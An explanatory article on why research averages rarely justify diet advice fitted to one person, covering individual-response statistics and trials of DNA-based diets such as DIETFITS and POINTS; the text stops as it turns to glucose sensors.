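# How AI assistants should answer requests for personal advice that the evidence cannot support

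## Why does a research average not say what will work for one person?

Many people ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for advice about their own bodies, including what to eat, which supplement to take, how to train and whether to try a medicine. Most of the research behind an answer compares groups. It can show that one diet did better than another on average, but it seldom shows which diet suits which person. An assistant overpersonalises when it presents advice as fitted to one person's body without evidence that the person's traits change what is best.

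A user who wants to lose weight pastes in her consumer DNA test results and two weeks of glucose sensor readings, and asks for "the exact diet for my body". With so much personal data, it can seem possible to calculate an exact answer.

She may want a plan that fits her life. She dislikes fish, cooks twice a week and has a tight budget. Fitting the advice to these facts is practical tailoring, which requires no claim about how her body responds to food. It matters even if a diet has the same effect on everyone because people weigh benefits, harms and costs differently, according to *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?*

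She may also have a condition that changes what is safe or effective for her. In a person with coeliac disease, gluten provokes an immune reaction that damages the small intestine. A person with advanced kidney disease may have to limit potassium, and someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin has to keep vitamin K intake steady. These are established effect modifiers, personal traits that trials or well-understood biology have shown to change how well or how safely a treatment works. *Time to reality check the promises of machine learning-powered precision medicine* says that fitting treatment to the person requires effects to differ between people and at least part of that difference to be predictable. Medicine has met both requirements mainly where the cause of the variation is easy to identify, as in diseases with a dominant genetic component. Overlooking a user's coeliac disease would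 be a worse mistake for an assistant than overpersonalising.

The most natural reading of her question, though, is that she wants to know which of the diets open to a healthy adult will work best for her because of her genes and her glucose curve. The evidence usually doesn't support that kind of prediction about one person.

### One person, two outcomes

Suppose a user is choosing between a low-carbohydrate and a low-fat diet. Her individual response is the difference between what she would weigh after six months on the first and what she would weigh after the same six months on the second. She can live through those six months only once, so one of the two weights can never be measured. Holland (1986) called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" in *Statistics and Causal Inference*.

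Researchers measure the average effect across a group instead of the effect on one person. They randomly assign many people to a low-fat or a low-carbohydrate diet and compare the group means. Because chance alone decides who gets which diet, the low-fat group shows how the low-carbohydrate group would have done, on average, on the low-fat diet. The difference between the means is the average effect.

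Suppose the average effect in a trial is 2 kg of extra weight loss on a low-carbohydrate diet (an invented figure). Everyone might lose 2 kg more on that diet, or half the people might lose 4 kg more and the other half nothing extra, or half might lose 10 kg more while the other half do 6 kg worse. The trial would report the same average in all three cases. If the effect is the same for everyone, the average is also each person's effect. But if effects vary widely, Holland wrote, the average may be irrelevant to the one person of interest, however carefully researchers estimate it.

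How well an average predicts one person's result depends on how much individual responses vary. They almost certainly vary somewhat. *On the Relationship between Treatment Effect Heterogeneity and the Variability Ratio* (2020) treats perfect uniformity as impossible in practice and the size of the variation as the question worth studying. Until someone has measured that variation for a given diet, the average remains the best single guess for a person about whom nothing relevant is known. Adding personal details narrows the group, but the estimate still describes a group. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* that even the "individual" risk from a medical prediction model is the risk among people who share the same recorded traits.

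### What a wide spread contains

The usual argument for personalised diets starts from the different results people get on the same diet. *A Randomized Clinical Trial of a Standardized Pumpkin-Seed-Derived Peptide Extract* cites the wide range of weight changes within each diet group of DIETFITS, a large trial of low-fat and low-carbohydrate diets, to support the idea that averages hide meaningful differences between people. *Baseline Characteristics of Weight-Loss Success in a Personalized Nutrition Intervention* starts from a trial in which a personalised diet did no better than a standard one, but notes "considerable variability" in weight loss and looks for traits that might predict it. The same pattern appears in exercise research. *Interindividual Differences in Trainability and Moderators of Cardiorespiratory Fitness* (2022) cites individual changes in fitness ranging from a loss of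 about 3 to a gain of about 16 ml of oxygen per kilogram per minute after 24 weeks of standard aerobic training, but describes the evidence for true differences in trainability as limited.

People's results can vary widely even when there is little evidence that they respond differently to training. *An appraisal of the SDIR as an estimate of true individual differences* (Bonafiglia, Brennan and colleagues, 2019) separates an observed change into several parts. Some of it is the effect of the training, and some is measurement error, from the equipment and from ordinary day-to-day fluctuation. Some would have happened anyway, because over six months people move house, sleep badly, start cycling to work or eat more, and this part tends to grow as a study gets longer. Some reflects adherence, since not everyone completes the programme.

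A person's measured weight change during a weight programme can be misleading even when the scales are accurate. According to *Issues in the determination of “responders” and “non-responders” in physiological research*, by Atkinson, Williamson and Batterham, two weighings a few days apart probably differ by less than 0.5 per cent, but the same person's weight varies considerably more over the 6 to 12 months of a typical programme. That variation is still counted as part of the person's "response".

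Selection can also make a treatment look more effective than it is. Senn (2018), in *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine*, describes a patient who enters a trial because her blood pressure is above 130/90, takes a drug, and later has a reading of 120/80. The drug may have worked, or her usual pressure may be 125/85 and she was measured first on a bad day and then on a good one. People who start a diet when their weight is at a peak can likewise mistake normal variation for an effect of the diet.

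In *Individual response to treatment* (2004), the statistician Stephen Senn imagines 1,000 men with erectile dysfunction who each try a new treatment once. It succeeds in 700. This result fits equally well with a drug that always works for 70 per cent of patients, which is what most readers conclude, and a drug that works for every patient on 70 per cent of occasions. In the second case, there is no special group of patients to identify, so there is no reason to look for a gene that sets them apart.

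Sorting people into "responders" and "non-responders" makes things worse. In another of Senn's examples, a new asthma drug improves every patient's breathing by exactly 250 ml compared with the old one, and doctors count an improvement of 200 ml or more as worthwhile. Repeated measurements of the same patient have a standard deviation of 100 ml, so the difference between two measurements has a standard deviation of √2 × 100, or about 141 ml. Because of this variation alone, 36 per cent of patients would show an improvement below 200 ml, and a researcher would wrongly label them non-responders.

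Atkinson and colleagues simulated 1,000 people whose fitness all truly improved by 3.6 ml per kilogram per minute with training. They added realistic noise and counted anyone who appeared to gain 5 or more as a responder. They found 363 responders, although nobody had truly gained that much. About 13 per cent of the simulated control group, whose fitness had not truly changed, passed the same threshold.

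Those two cases are invented, but real trials show signs of the same thing. Senn cites a trial in which 71 patients each received a lower and a higher dose of the same drug. Twenty improved on both doses, 29 on neither, and 14 only on the higher dose, as expected. But eight improved only on the lower dose. Drugs rarely work that way, so it is more likely that a patient's response varied from one occasion to the next.

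### Subtracting the spread of the control arm

A control group offers a way to do better than staring at the spread. Its members do not follow the diet, but their weight wanders, their measurements contain error and their lives change too. If the treated group varies more than the control group does, the excess may come from differences in response. Atkinson and Batterham (2015), in *True and false interindividual differences in the physiological response to an intervention*, set this reasoning out for physiologists, and exercise and nutrition researchers now use it widely. The formula is

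SD(response) = √( SD(treated arm)² − SD(control arm)² )

where SD is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far individual results lie from the group mean, and each arm's SD refers to its members' changes over the trial. The squares are there because independent sources of variation add up as squares.

Here is an example with invented figures. In a year-long trial, people on a diet lose 5 kg on average and people in the control group lose 1 kg, so the average effect is 4 kg. The SD of weight change is 6.0 kg on the diet and 5.8 kg in the control group. Then

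SD(response) = √(36.00 − 33.64) = √2.36 ≈ 1.5 kg.

If the results follow a bell curve, 95 per cent of the dieters end up somewhere between a loss of about 17 kg and a gain of about 7 kg. The diet's effect averaged 4 kg with an SD of 1.5 kg, so it made a difference of between 1 and 7 kg for nearly everyone. The rest of the spread would have been there without the diet, so the wide range of results does not prove that bodies respond to it in enormously different ways.

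Published estimates for weight are about this size. Smith, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis comparing heterogeneity in body mass responses*, pooled 25 randomised trials with 3,340 participants and compared the spread of results on low-carbohydrate and low-fat diets. The excess, as an SD, was 1.4 kg, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.1 to 2.3 kg. For weight change after supervised exercise, Williamson, Atkinson and Batterham (2018), in *Inter-individual differences in weight change following exercise interventions*, pooled 12 trials with 1,500 participants and obtained 0.8 kg, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.4 kg. (An SD cannot be negative, but researchers by convention add a minus sign when the control group is more variable, because the formula would otherwise require the square root of a negative number.) Beyond diet and exercise, *Does evidence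 support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?* found that in most published trials the treatment scarcely changed the spread of outcomes or reduced it.

The findings are mixed. Senior, Gosby and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-analysis of variance*, reported that low-carbohydrate diets on which people ate as much as they liked may produce more variable results than calorie-restricted diets. The cause could be biological, or it could be that only one group had a calorie target. The method can also return a large value, as it does for a hypothetical supplement study in *A Statistical Framework to Interpret Individual Response to Intervention*. In that example, the SD of the change in carnosine, a compound stored in muscle, is 5.22 units with the supplement and 1.24 without it. The formula gives about 5.1, so nearly all the spread would come from the supplement.

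The first weakness of such an estimate is its imprecision. In the invented diet trial with 200 people per arm, sampling error alone would typically move each of the two SDs by about 0.3 kg, which is more than the 0.2 kg gap that the calculation depends on. Even with 1,000 simulated people per group and no true differences, Atkinson and colleagues got an estimate of 0.83 with an interval from −1.29 to 1.75. Estimates from small trials are much less precise. *Heavy resistance exercise training in older men* put the response SD for maximal strength after eight weeks at 14 newton-metres, with an interval from −5 to 21. *Inter-Individual Heterogeneity in Aerobic Training Adaptations* follows the rule that an interval including zero means there is insufficient evidence of real differences. Such an interval does not show that everyone responds alike. The range in which Smith and colleagues expected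 the true figure in a new trial to lie also excludes very little, since it runs from −6.3 to 10.4 kg.

The formula also assumes that error and natural change are equally large in both arms. That is often reasonable in a drug trial with a dummy pill. In a diet or exercise trial, however, people know which group they are in, and some are unhappy with it. Bonafiglia and colleagues pooled six exercise trials and found that 12.8 per cent of control participants dropped out for this reason, against 3.4 per cent of those assigned to exercise. Those who stay may also change their habits; in one large trial, changes in diet and daily activity varied to different degrees in the two groups. Differences in adherence add to the spread of results in the treated arm only, so the formula counts them as differences in response. A person who abandons a diet in the third week does respond differently from one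 who keeps to it, but a gene test will not solve that problem, and a plan with food she likes might.

### Why equal spreads do not prove identical responses

One more assumption sits inside the subtraction, and more data of the same kind cannot remove it. A treated person's result is what would have happened anyway plus that person's response. The spread of the sum therefore depends on how the two parts go together:

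SD(treated)² = SD(control)² + SD(response)² + 2 × covariance(what would have happened anyway, response).

The formula drops the last term, on the assumption that people who would have done well without the diet benefit from it neither more nor less than others do.

Suppose this is false. In an invented trial, half the people would stay at the same weight without the diet and lose 6 kg on it. The other half would lose 4 kg without the diet, perhaps because they already have a routine that works, but only 2 kg on it because it disrupts that routine. The weight changes are then 0 and −4 kg in the control arm, and −6 and −2 kg in the diet arm. Both arms have an SD of 2 kg, so the formula gives zero, even though the diet makes half the people lose 6 kg more than they otherwise would and the other half 2 kg less.

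Galanter, Carone and colleagues (2022), in *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed*, object on these grounds to researchers who had inferred from similar spreads in antidepressant trials that matching patients to treatments would bring little benefit. They explain that the SD of individual response must be at least the difference between the two arms' SDs and at most their sum. For SDs of 6.0 and 5.8 kg, that range is 0.2 to 11.8 kg. The upper limit would require a perfect reversal, in which those who would do best without the diet do worst on it. Nobody has a good reason to expect that, but the trial's figures cannot rule it out. *Beyond Conditional Averages* (2022) similarly concludes that a trial can reveal that effects differ, but that measuring how much they differ requires an untestable assumption about how the response relates to the untreated outcome.

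A low figure from the formula is therefore a reason to expect little from a search for personal traits, but it doesn't prove that the search would fail. For fitness, Ross, Goodpaster and colleagues (2019) wrote a consensus statement that cites twin and family studies, and selective breeding experiments in mice and rats, as evidence that individuals differ considerably in how they respond to exercise. This is a serious argument because it doesn't rely on the spread in a trial arm, but it leaves open which measurable trait a trainer or an assistant should act on. For medicines, Senn (2014) wrote in *Mastering variation* that both companies and regulators were convinced that response has a strong personal element, and added, "The truth is that nobody knows".

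The best choice can be the same for everybody even when people's responses differ. Galanter and colleagues show that this happens when the average effect is large compared with the variation around it. In the invented diet trial, with an average effect of 4 kg and a response SD of 1.5 kg, fewer than one person in 200 would have done better without the diet. To tailor its advice, an assistant needs evidence that some people do better on a different option, and a way of telling whether the user is one of them. *Interindividual Differences in Trainability and Moderators of Cardiorespiratory Fitness* recommends choosing exercise programmes with large average effects, because those give any individual the best chance of a worthwhile gain.

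### Evidence that would show a real difference

The most direct way to test whether response to a treatment is a stable trait is to repeat the comparison within the same people. Each participant takes treatment A and treatment B, then both again, ideally in random order. In Senn's asthma example, 24 of 32 patients do clearly better on the new drug in the first round. If response is a stable trait, the same 24 do better in the second round. If luck decides each time, about 18 patients do better in both rounds, 12 in just one and 2 in neither. Each round shows 24 successes out of 32 in both cases, so a second round is needed to tell them apart. An N-of-1 trial applies the same design to one person.

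This approach depends on two conditions that Holland calls "temporal stability" and "causal transience". Temporal stability means that the person would react the same way this month as next month. Causal transience means that the first treatment has no lasting effect that alters the result of the second. Headaches, sleep and the rise in blood sugar after a meal may come close to meeting both conditions. A year of weight loss does not, because it changes the body that starts the second year. The user's two weeks of glucose readings still fall short, because they record whatever she happened to eat, without a planned and repeated comparison. A thin personal record can even mislead more than a group average. Senn notes that for measurements such as cholesterol and pain scores, the average of all participants can predict a person's value better than a single earlier reading from that person.

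Repeated crossover trials also show the upper limit of how much genetics could explain. People differ in more than their genes, so differences in response between genetic groups cannot exceed the differences between individuals. Senn concludes that researchers should establish that stable individual responses exist before looking for the genes behind them. Researchers usually do the reverse. Senn explains in *Individual therapy* that this is because trials that could isolate individual response are rare, so nobody knows how much of the variation between patients is genetic.

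The other route is to test a named trait. Researchers predict in advance that, for example, carriers of a gene variant will do better on a low-carbohydrate diet, then randomise both carriers and non-carriers to a low-carbohydrate or low-fat diet and compare the effects. If the low-carbohydrate diet produces 3 kg more weight loss than the low-fat diet among carriers and 1 kg more among non-carriers (invented figures again), the trait-by-treatment interaction is 2 kg. Researchers have to test that 2 kg difference directly, because an effect could be statistically significant among carriers but not non-carriers simply because one group was smaller or had noisier data. A trial can also randomise people to a diet that matches their genotype or to one that does not, as *The Personalized Nutrition Study (POINTS)* did.

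This approach has worked in cancer medicine. Doctors use some drugs only when a cancer has a specific genetic defect, such as a change in the HER2 gene in breast cancer or the BCR–ABL fusion gene in leukaemia. Researchers defined those patient groups before testing the drugs. But Senn cites an estimate that such drugs benefit fewer than 7 per cent of US patients with advanced cancer.

The final test of a model is whether its predictions hold for new participants, and some impressive models have failed it. *Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions* (Konigorski, Vedder and colleagues, 2026) describes machine-learning models that predicted how patients with schizophrenia would fare on treatment. Within the original trial the models scored above 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On independent trials with the same treatments and similar patients,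 they scored about 0.5. According to the paper, an AI model trained on population data could be sure of recommending the best treatment for one person if the treatment works for everyone all the time, if it always works in a situation the model can recognise, or if the model has enough information about the person and the context and has learned which option is best for every combination. The user with the DNA report is assuming that the third condition holds.

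### Why subgroup findings so often fail

Many published claims that a trait determines the best treatment fail when retested. One cause is low statistical power. If a trial is just large enough to detect an average effect of 2 kg, and a gene variant splits its participants into two equal halves, the estimate for each half has twice the variance of the original, and the difference between the halves has four times the variance. Detecting a 2 kg difference between carriers and non-carriers therefore takes four times as many people. Detecting a 1 kg difference takes sixteen times as many, and more if carriers are rare. Few nutrition trials are nearly that large. *Threshold‐crossing* calls any realistic trial "hopelessly underpowered" when many uncommon markers are involved. When a small study does find an interaction, the estimate is probably too large, since only an exaggerated one could have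 stood out from the noise.

Testing many traits makes a false finding likely even when none of them matters. If a team tests 20 unrelated traits that have no influence, and accepts the usual 5 per cent risk of a false positive for each, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Testing several outcomes, time points or cut-offs between "high" and "low" raises the chance further. If the team then reports only the trait that seemed to matter and leaves out the other 19, neither a reader nor an assistant that learned from the published papers has any way to discount the result.

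A chance pattern in a trial can look like a real difference between patients. The β-blocker heart attack trial tested propranolol in 31 centres, and 7.2 per cent of patients on the drug died, compared with 9.8 per cent on placebo. In 10 of the centres, however, more patients died on the drug than on placebo. Another team compared those 10 centres with the other 21, found a significant difference, and suggested that the drug might harm some kinds of patient. Senn objects that the team had sorted the centres by result before comparing their results, which all but guarantees a difference. Because the centres were so small and deaths so uncommon, chance alone should produce about 10 such reversals in 31. Senn and a colleague re-analysed the trial and found no more variation between centres than would be expected by chance.

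Sorting people into responders and non-responders on one measurement each also causes errors, because a single measurement partly reflects day-to-day variation. If researchers then look for a gene that separates the two groups, they are partly looking for a genetic explanation of that variation. Senn thinks this is one of many reasons why so many proposed biomarkers fail. The long list of variants in a DNA report gives researchers many more ways to split the same few hundred participants.

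## Can a DNA test tell someone which diet to follow?

Several companies sell DNA tests that they say will show which foods suit a customer's genes. GenoPalate advertises more than 175,000 sales of its *DNA Nutrition Analysis + Expert Coaching*, which scores over 300 foods and sets daily intake ranges for vitamins and minerals. Customers can take a test at home or upload the data file from an ancestry test they have already taken.

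These products are based on nutrigenomics, which strictly means the study of how nutrients affect gene activity. But people also use the word for how genes affect the body's reaction to food, according to CHCPBC's *Dietetics Nutrigenomics Q&A* (2024), a guide from the regulator of dietitians in British Columbia. Dieters care about this second meaning.

### From a gene variant to a line in a report

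Any two people's DNA differs at millions of single positions, and each alternative version is a variant. To look for a nutrigenomic association, researchers take people whose diet and weight they have recorded, read some of their variants from blood or saliva, and fit a model such as

weight change = a + b × variant + c × diet + d × (variant × diet)

where "variant" is 1 for carriers and 0 for everyone else, and "diet" is 1 for low-carbohydrate and 0 for low-fat. Here b is the difference between carriers and non-carriers on the low-fat diet, and c is the effect of switching non-carriers to the low-carbohydrate diet. The last number, d, is how much more or less that switch does for carriers. It is the trait-by-treatment interaction, and a genetic diet recommendation depends on it.

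Most of what geneticists know about body weight concerns which genetic variants are associated with being heavier or lighter. *Associations between Genotype–Diet Interactions and Weight Loss* (Bayer, Winkler and colleagues, 2020) cites 941 places in the genome linked to body mass index (BMI), which together account for about 6 per cent of its variation. One variant, in the gene MC4R, is associated with a BMI 0.23 points higher, or about 0.7 kg for someone 1.70 m tall. Knowing that carriers are slightly heavier on average doesn't show whether they should cut fat or carbohydrate.

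Consumer reports tend to blur this difference. A table in GenoPalate's *How Your Genes Can Impact Your Health* pairs nutrients with genes and a "related health outcome". It lists FTO, the best-known obesity gene, beside total fat, carbohydrate, fibre and protein, usually with BMI or obesity as the outcome. Somebody then has to turn each pairing into advice. *Effects of Personalized Nutrition Education Tailored to Individual Genetic Risk Profiles* (Jung and Park, 2026) lists its advice for each trait in a panel modelled on commercial reports. For variants linked to appetite, the advice was to drink water before meals, control portion sizes and brush one's teeth after eating. That may well help, but the same advice would apply to anyone who wanted to eat less.

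### Three genes and a cheek swab

One claim used to sell DNA tests, and later examined in a large trial, was that a person's variants in three genes show whether a low-fat or a low-carbohydrate diet suits them. All three genes could plausibly affect weight. FABP2 codes for a protein that carries fatty acids inside gut cells, PPARG helps control the development of fat cells, and ADRB2 codes for an adrenaline receptor involved in releasing stored fat.

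According to Live Science's *Can a Genetic Test Help You Lose Weight?*, the US company Interleukin Genetics began selling a weight-management test in 2009. It had searched published studies for genes linked both to body weight and to the response to diet or exercise, and chose four. Customers mailed in a cheek swab, and the company told them whether to cut carbohydrate, cut fat or eat a generally balanced diet. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reported at the launch that the company had used "validated genetic markers".

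The best-known evidence for the test came a year later. Stanford researchers had earlier randomly assigned 311 women to one of four popular diets in the A TO Z trial. MDedge's *Genotype May Help Predict Best Diet Response* reports that Interleukin suggested trying its test on the participants after the trial ended, and 133 women gave DNA. On Atkins, the diet lowest in carbohydrate, women with the "low-carb" pattern lost just under 6 kg in a year and the others about 1 kg. On Ornish, the diet lowest in fat, women with the "low-fat" pattern lost more than 6 kg and the others about 1.5 kg. Most readers got the version in HealthDay's *DNA Test May Predict Weight Loss Success*, which said that women on the matching diet lost two to three times as much as the others.

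These differences are enormous for a diet study and should have raised suspicion. Only 67 of the 133 women had been on Atkins or Ornish, so the four groups in the comparison averaged about 17 women each. Fewer than half of the original participants had given DNA, the company had paid for research support, and several authors had financial ties to it. Christopher Gardner, who led the Stanford work, later attributed the result to outliers. Scientific American's *Matching DNA to a Diet Does Not Work* explains that a few women on matching diets had been fanatical about calories and exercise, while a few on mismatched diets had gone through a divorce or some other upheaval and gained weight.

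### DIETFITS

Gardner and his colleagues then tested the claim in DIETFITS, a randomized trial that cost $8 million. They assigned 609 overweight or obese adults aged 18 to 50, none with diabetes, to a healthy low-fat or a healthy low-carbohydrate diet for 12 months. Each participant could attend 22 sessions with a dietitian. According to Stanford Medicine's *One Diet Does Not Fit All*, participants first cut fat or carbohydrate to 20 g a day for eight weeks, then slowly added it back until they reached the lowest level they thought they could keep up for good. The two groups did eat differently. Halfway through, the low-fat group was eating 50 g of fat and 211 g of carbohydrate a day, while the low-carbohydrate group was eating 87 g of fat and 113 g of carbohydrate.

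The low-fat group lost 5.3 kg on average and the low-carbohydrate group 6.0 kg, according to *Low fat or low carbohydrate diets seem just as effective*, a summary from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research. The difference was 0.7 kg, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.2 to 1.6 kg.

Of the 609 participants, 244 had the genetic pattern that supposedly suited a low-fat diet and 180 had the one that supposedly suited a low-carbohydrate diet; the rest had neither. Random assignment put 130 of the 244 and 97 of the 180 on the diet that matched their pattern. Weight loss did not differ significantly between these 227 people and the 197 who were mismatched. *Should carbohydrate-modified diets be the first option for weight loss* reports P = 0.20 for the interaction between diet and genotype, which means that an interaction at least this large would turn up by chance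 about one time in five if the genes made no difference. The researchers also tested insulin secretion, measured half an hour after a glucose drink, because some earlier work suggested that it might predict who does better on low-carbohydrate diets. The interaction between diet and insulin secretion had P = 0.47.

The trial's size allows a rough estimate of the benefit from matching that it could have missed. Scaling the confidence interval for the difference between the two diets to groups of 227 and 197 gives a margin of about 1.1 kg either way. In Gardner's earlier data, the matched women had lost about 4 kg more than the mismatched ones, and an advantage that large would have been hard to miss. "We didn't replicate that study, we didn't even come close," he told the health news outlet STAT.

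### POINTS and its interval

The three variants may have been the wrong ones. The POINTS trial, published in 2023, used ten, chosen because earlier studies had linked them to different results on high-fat and high-carbohydrate diets. Participants supplied raw data from consumer tests such as 23andMe, as the user with the DNA report might do in a chat. Of the 275 people with results, the researchers excluded 106 because their scores predicted that they would do well on both diets or on neither. They randomly assigned 145 of the others to get either 40 or 20 per cent of their energy from fat, with the same calorie deficit. Nobody learned their genetic type until the end, so belief in the match could not affect the result.

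After 12 weeks, the 122 people in the analysis had lost 5.3 kg on matched diets and 4.8 kg on mismatched ones. The adjusted difference was 0.6 kg in favour of matching, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.1 kg in favour to 0.9 kg against.

So the data are compatible with anything from a 2.1 kg advantage for the matching diet to a 0.9 kg disadvantage. They make a large benefit at 12 weeks unlikely, but they don't rule out a benefit of 1 kg, which would matter to some dieters, so they don't show that matching has no effect. The result is least certain for the 37 people with the carbohydrate type, whose interval ran from −3.9 to 1.3 kg. The trial also doesn't show whether a difference would emerge over a year, or whether genes matter on a much stricter low-carbohydrate diet, since even its high-fat diet took 45 per cent of its energy from carbohydrate.

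### The wider record

Most other claims of this kind have had less testing. Bayer and colleagues found 27 articles, based on eight trials, on whether any of 91 genetic variants changed the effect of diet on weight loss. Researchers had tested 80 of the variants only once for an interaction with fat intake. Six of those 80 showed a significant interaction, and four would be expected to do so by chance alone.

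Few variants have been tested a second time, and most of those findings were not replicated. In a Spanish study of 1,465 people, carriers of a PPARG variant lost less weight on a high-fat diet, but a European trial called NUGENOB found no such interaction. In NUGENOB, people with two copies of one version of the gene TFAP2B seemed to do better on low-fat diets, while those with two copies of the other seemed to do better on high-fat diets. That kind of reversal would be needed to justify choosing a diet by DNA, but another trial, DiOGenes, did not confirm it. The evidence for an HNF1A variant was slightly stronger, because an interaction with diet appeared in two trials after six months, but it had disappeared by two years.

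Shyam, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Personalized Nutrition on Dietary, Physical Activity, and Health Outcomes*, reviewed nine randomised trials with 2,322 participants and found no consistent benefit from gene-based advice. More than two thirds of the participants came from Food4Me, a European trial in which adding genetic information to personal advice generally did not improve the outcome further. The clearest exception was a trial in which researchers told carriers of a variant linked to blood pressure to limit sodium. The share of carriers who met the sodium target rose from 19 to 34 per cent in a year, while the control group did not change significantly. That change is useful, but the warning itself may have caused it, and it doesn't show that carriers benefit more than other people from eating less salt.

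### Would a score built from more variants do better?

Companies that sell the tests responded to DIETFITS. A scientist at DNAFit said that genes beyond those three also affect weight loss. A spokeswoman for Habit agreed that DNA alone "isn't enough" and said the company also used blood markers. This is a fair reply in principle, because three variants are a tiny sample of the genome, and many small effects could add up to one that can't be seen in any single variant.

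The best evidence for choosing a diet by DNA test comes from POUNDS Lost, a two-year trial that randomly assigned people to diets with different amounts of protein and fat. *Gene–Diet Interactions in Type 2 Diabetes* describes an analysis that combined 31 variants into a score for 744 participants. Among white participants, the association between protein intake and fasting insulin varied with the score, as did the associations for three other measures of blood sugar control (P values between 0.01 and 0.05). Bossowska, Bossowski and colleagues (2026), in *Personalised Nutrition in Obesity and Prediabetes*, report that the association between protein and fasting glucose in the same trial varied with a 159-variant score (P = 0.0007). These results are worth following up, but they come from one set of participants and concern blood markers. Neither shows that using a score to choose someone's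 diet leads to a better result.

Three studies published in 2026 come closer to what companies sell, but their designs cannot isolate the genes:

- Mora-Jiménez, Campos-Perez and Martinez-Lopez (2026), in *Effects of a Nutrigenetic Diet on Fat Mass Loss*, assigned 58 adults to a standard diet or to one of two diets chosen from 21 variants. After eight weeks both groups had lost similar amounts of weight and fat, but the gene-based group had better insulin and inflammation results. Nobody received the "wrong" gene-based diet, so those two diets may simply be better than the standard one for everybody. The score also weighted each variant by its link to disease, which is a different thing from its effect on how someone responds to a diet.
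- In Jung and Park's trial, 43 people completed 12 weeks, and the gene-based group lost 3.35 kg against 0.91 kg in the control group. But the gene-based group also had weekly counselling, four times in person, and individual calorie targets, while the control group received general education materials. That alone could explain the difference.
- Bensimhon, Lichtenstein and Birk (2026), in *Nutrigenetic Tailored Diet Results in Long-Term (12 Months) Weight-Loss Compliance*, looked back at 426 adults on a programme that tested 425 variants. All of them had followed a diet adjusted to their genes and had telephone support from a dietitian, so there is no way to tell what the genes added.

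Jung and Park's introduction also lists POINTS among the trials that offer "preliminary support" for genetic advice, although POINTS found no significant advantage from matching diets to genotypes. An assistant that learned about the field from introductions like this one could repeat the mistake.

A convincing test of a better score would closely resemble DIETFITS, followed by a repeat that included people of other ancestries. Researchers would have to build the score from differences in how people respond to diets, and give every group the same counselling. If results varied as much as they did in DIETFITS, the trial would need roughly 1,000 people with a clear genetic prediction, compared with 424 in DIETFITS, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true 1 kg advantage.

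Even a real interaction between genes and diet may not change which diet a person should choose. Bossowska and colleagues report that a healthy diet was associated with about half the odds of disease in people at high genetic risk, and with little or no reduction in people at low genetic risk. If that holds up, genes affect how much a healthy diet helps, but nobody has found a genetic group that should eat an unhealthy diet.

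### Genes that do change the advice

Some genetic results justify specific advice. *Personalising dietary advice for disease prevention* notes that a few single variants have profound effects, while most of those found so far have minimal ones. Whether a result is useful depends on how large the variant's effect is, whether independent studies have confirmed it, and whether carriers should do something that non-carriers need not do.

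| Genetic trait | Size of the difference | Confirmed? | Does the advice change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenylketonuria | Severe brain damage without treatment | Yes | Yes: a strict lifelong limit on the amino acid phenylalanine |
| HLA-B\*57:01 and the HIV drug abacavir | High risk of a dangerous allergic reaction | Yes | Yes: carriers take another drug |
| Low lactase activity in adulthood | Discomfort after enough milk; many people tolerate a glass | Yes | Only if milk causes symptoms |
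| Two copies of the MTHFR 677T variant | Blood folate about 16 per cent lower on the same intake of folic acid | Yes | No |
| PPARG, ADRB2 and FABP2 pattern | About 4 kg in the early data, no significant difference in DIETFITS | No | No |
| Blood type | No difference from matching diet to type | No | No |

The PREDICT-1 trial of abacavir, an HIV drug, is an example of the evidence needed to show that a genetic test works. Researchers assigned 1,956 people with HIV either to standard care or to genetic screening before treatment. Skin testing confirmed allergic reactions to the drug in 2.7 per cent of the standard-care group and in none of the screened group. The trial tested whether using the gene test prevented these reactions, and most nutrigenomic associations have never been tested in this way.

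A diet report adds little even for some well-established traits. Hospitals detect phenylketonuria by measuring phenylalanine in a newborn's blood, so an adult who has it will almost always know already. The usual lactase variant predicts milk digestion well in people of European descent, but other populations carry different variants. A person who drinks milk without trouble also has no reason to stop, whatever their test result. A gene that helps answer one question about diet may not help with another. Bayer and colleagues list the lactase variant among those that showed no interaction with protein intake in weight loss.

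MTHFR is the trickiest case for an assistant because the gene's link to folate is real. It codes for an enzyme that helps the body process folate, and many websites tell carriers of the common variant to avoid folic acid and buy a more expensive form called methylfolate. But the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention says that people with the variant can process all types of folate, including folic acid. Folic acid is also the only form that trials have shown to prevent neural tube defects, so a woman who gives it up before pregnancy because of a DNA report could put her baby at risk. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advises doctors against ordering the MTHFR test to investigate blood clots or repeated miscarriage.

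The blood-type diet became popular through a 1996 book that recommended a meat-rich diet for type O and a mostly vegetarian one for type A. In 2014, researchers at the University of Toronto tested the idea in 1,455 adults. People who ate much like the type A diet recommends had healthier risk markers, whatever their blood type. A type A reader who tries the diet and feels better could believe that it worked because of her blood type.

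Professional bodies have been cautious about diet genetics for years. The Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics, the main US association of dietitians, took the position in 2014 that genetic testing for dietary advice was "not ready for routine dietetics practice". That position has since expired. In *Consensus Report of the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics*, Braakhuis, Monnard and colleagues (2021) reviewed 12 randomised trials and found insufficient evidence that adding genetic results to nutrition care improves outcomes. Even well-replicated interactions between genes and diet had rarely led to better results when trials applied them. Braakhuis and colleagues suggest that dietitians discuss a test's cost, risks and scientific support with clients who ask about it.

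Braakhuis and colleagues described the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of consumer tests as minimal. They also noted that companies use different genetic markers and attach different dietary advice to them. The same person could therefore get different diets from two companies.

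## Can a glucose sensor or gut test find the foods that suit one person?

A continuous glucose monitor measures part of how a person's body handles food, which a genetic diet report has to estimate from DNA. The small sensor, worn on the arm or abdomen, reads the glucose in the fluid under the skin every 5 to 15 minutes. Researchers usually measure the glucose response to a meal as the area between the glucose curve and its starting level over the next two hours. Dividing that area by the length of the period gives an average rise in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

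Some companies add a gut test. The customer posts a stool sample, a laboratory identifies the bacteria in it, and an algorithm uses the result to help predict how her glucose will respond to different foods.

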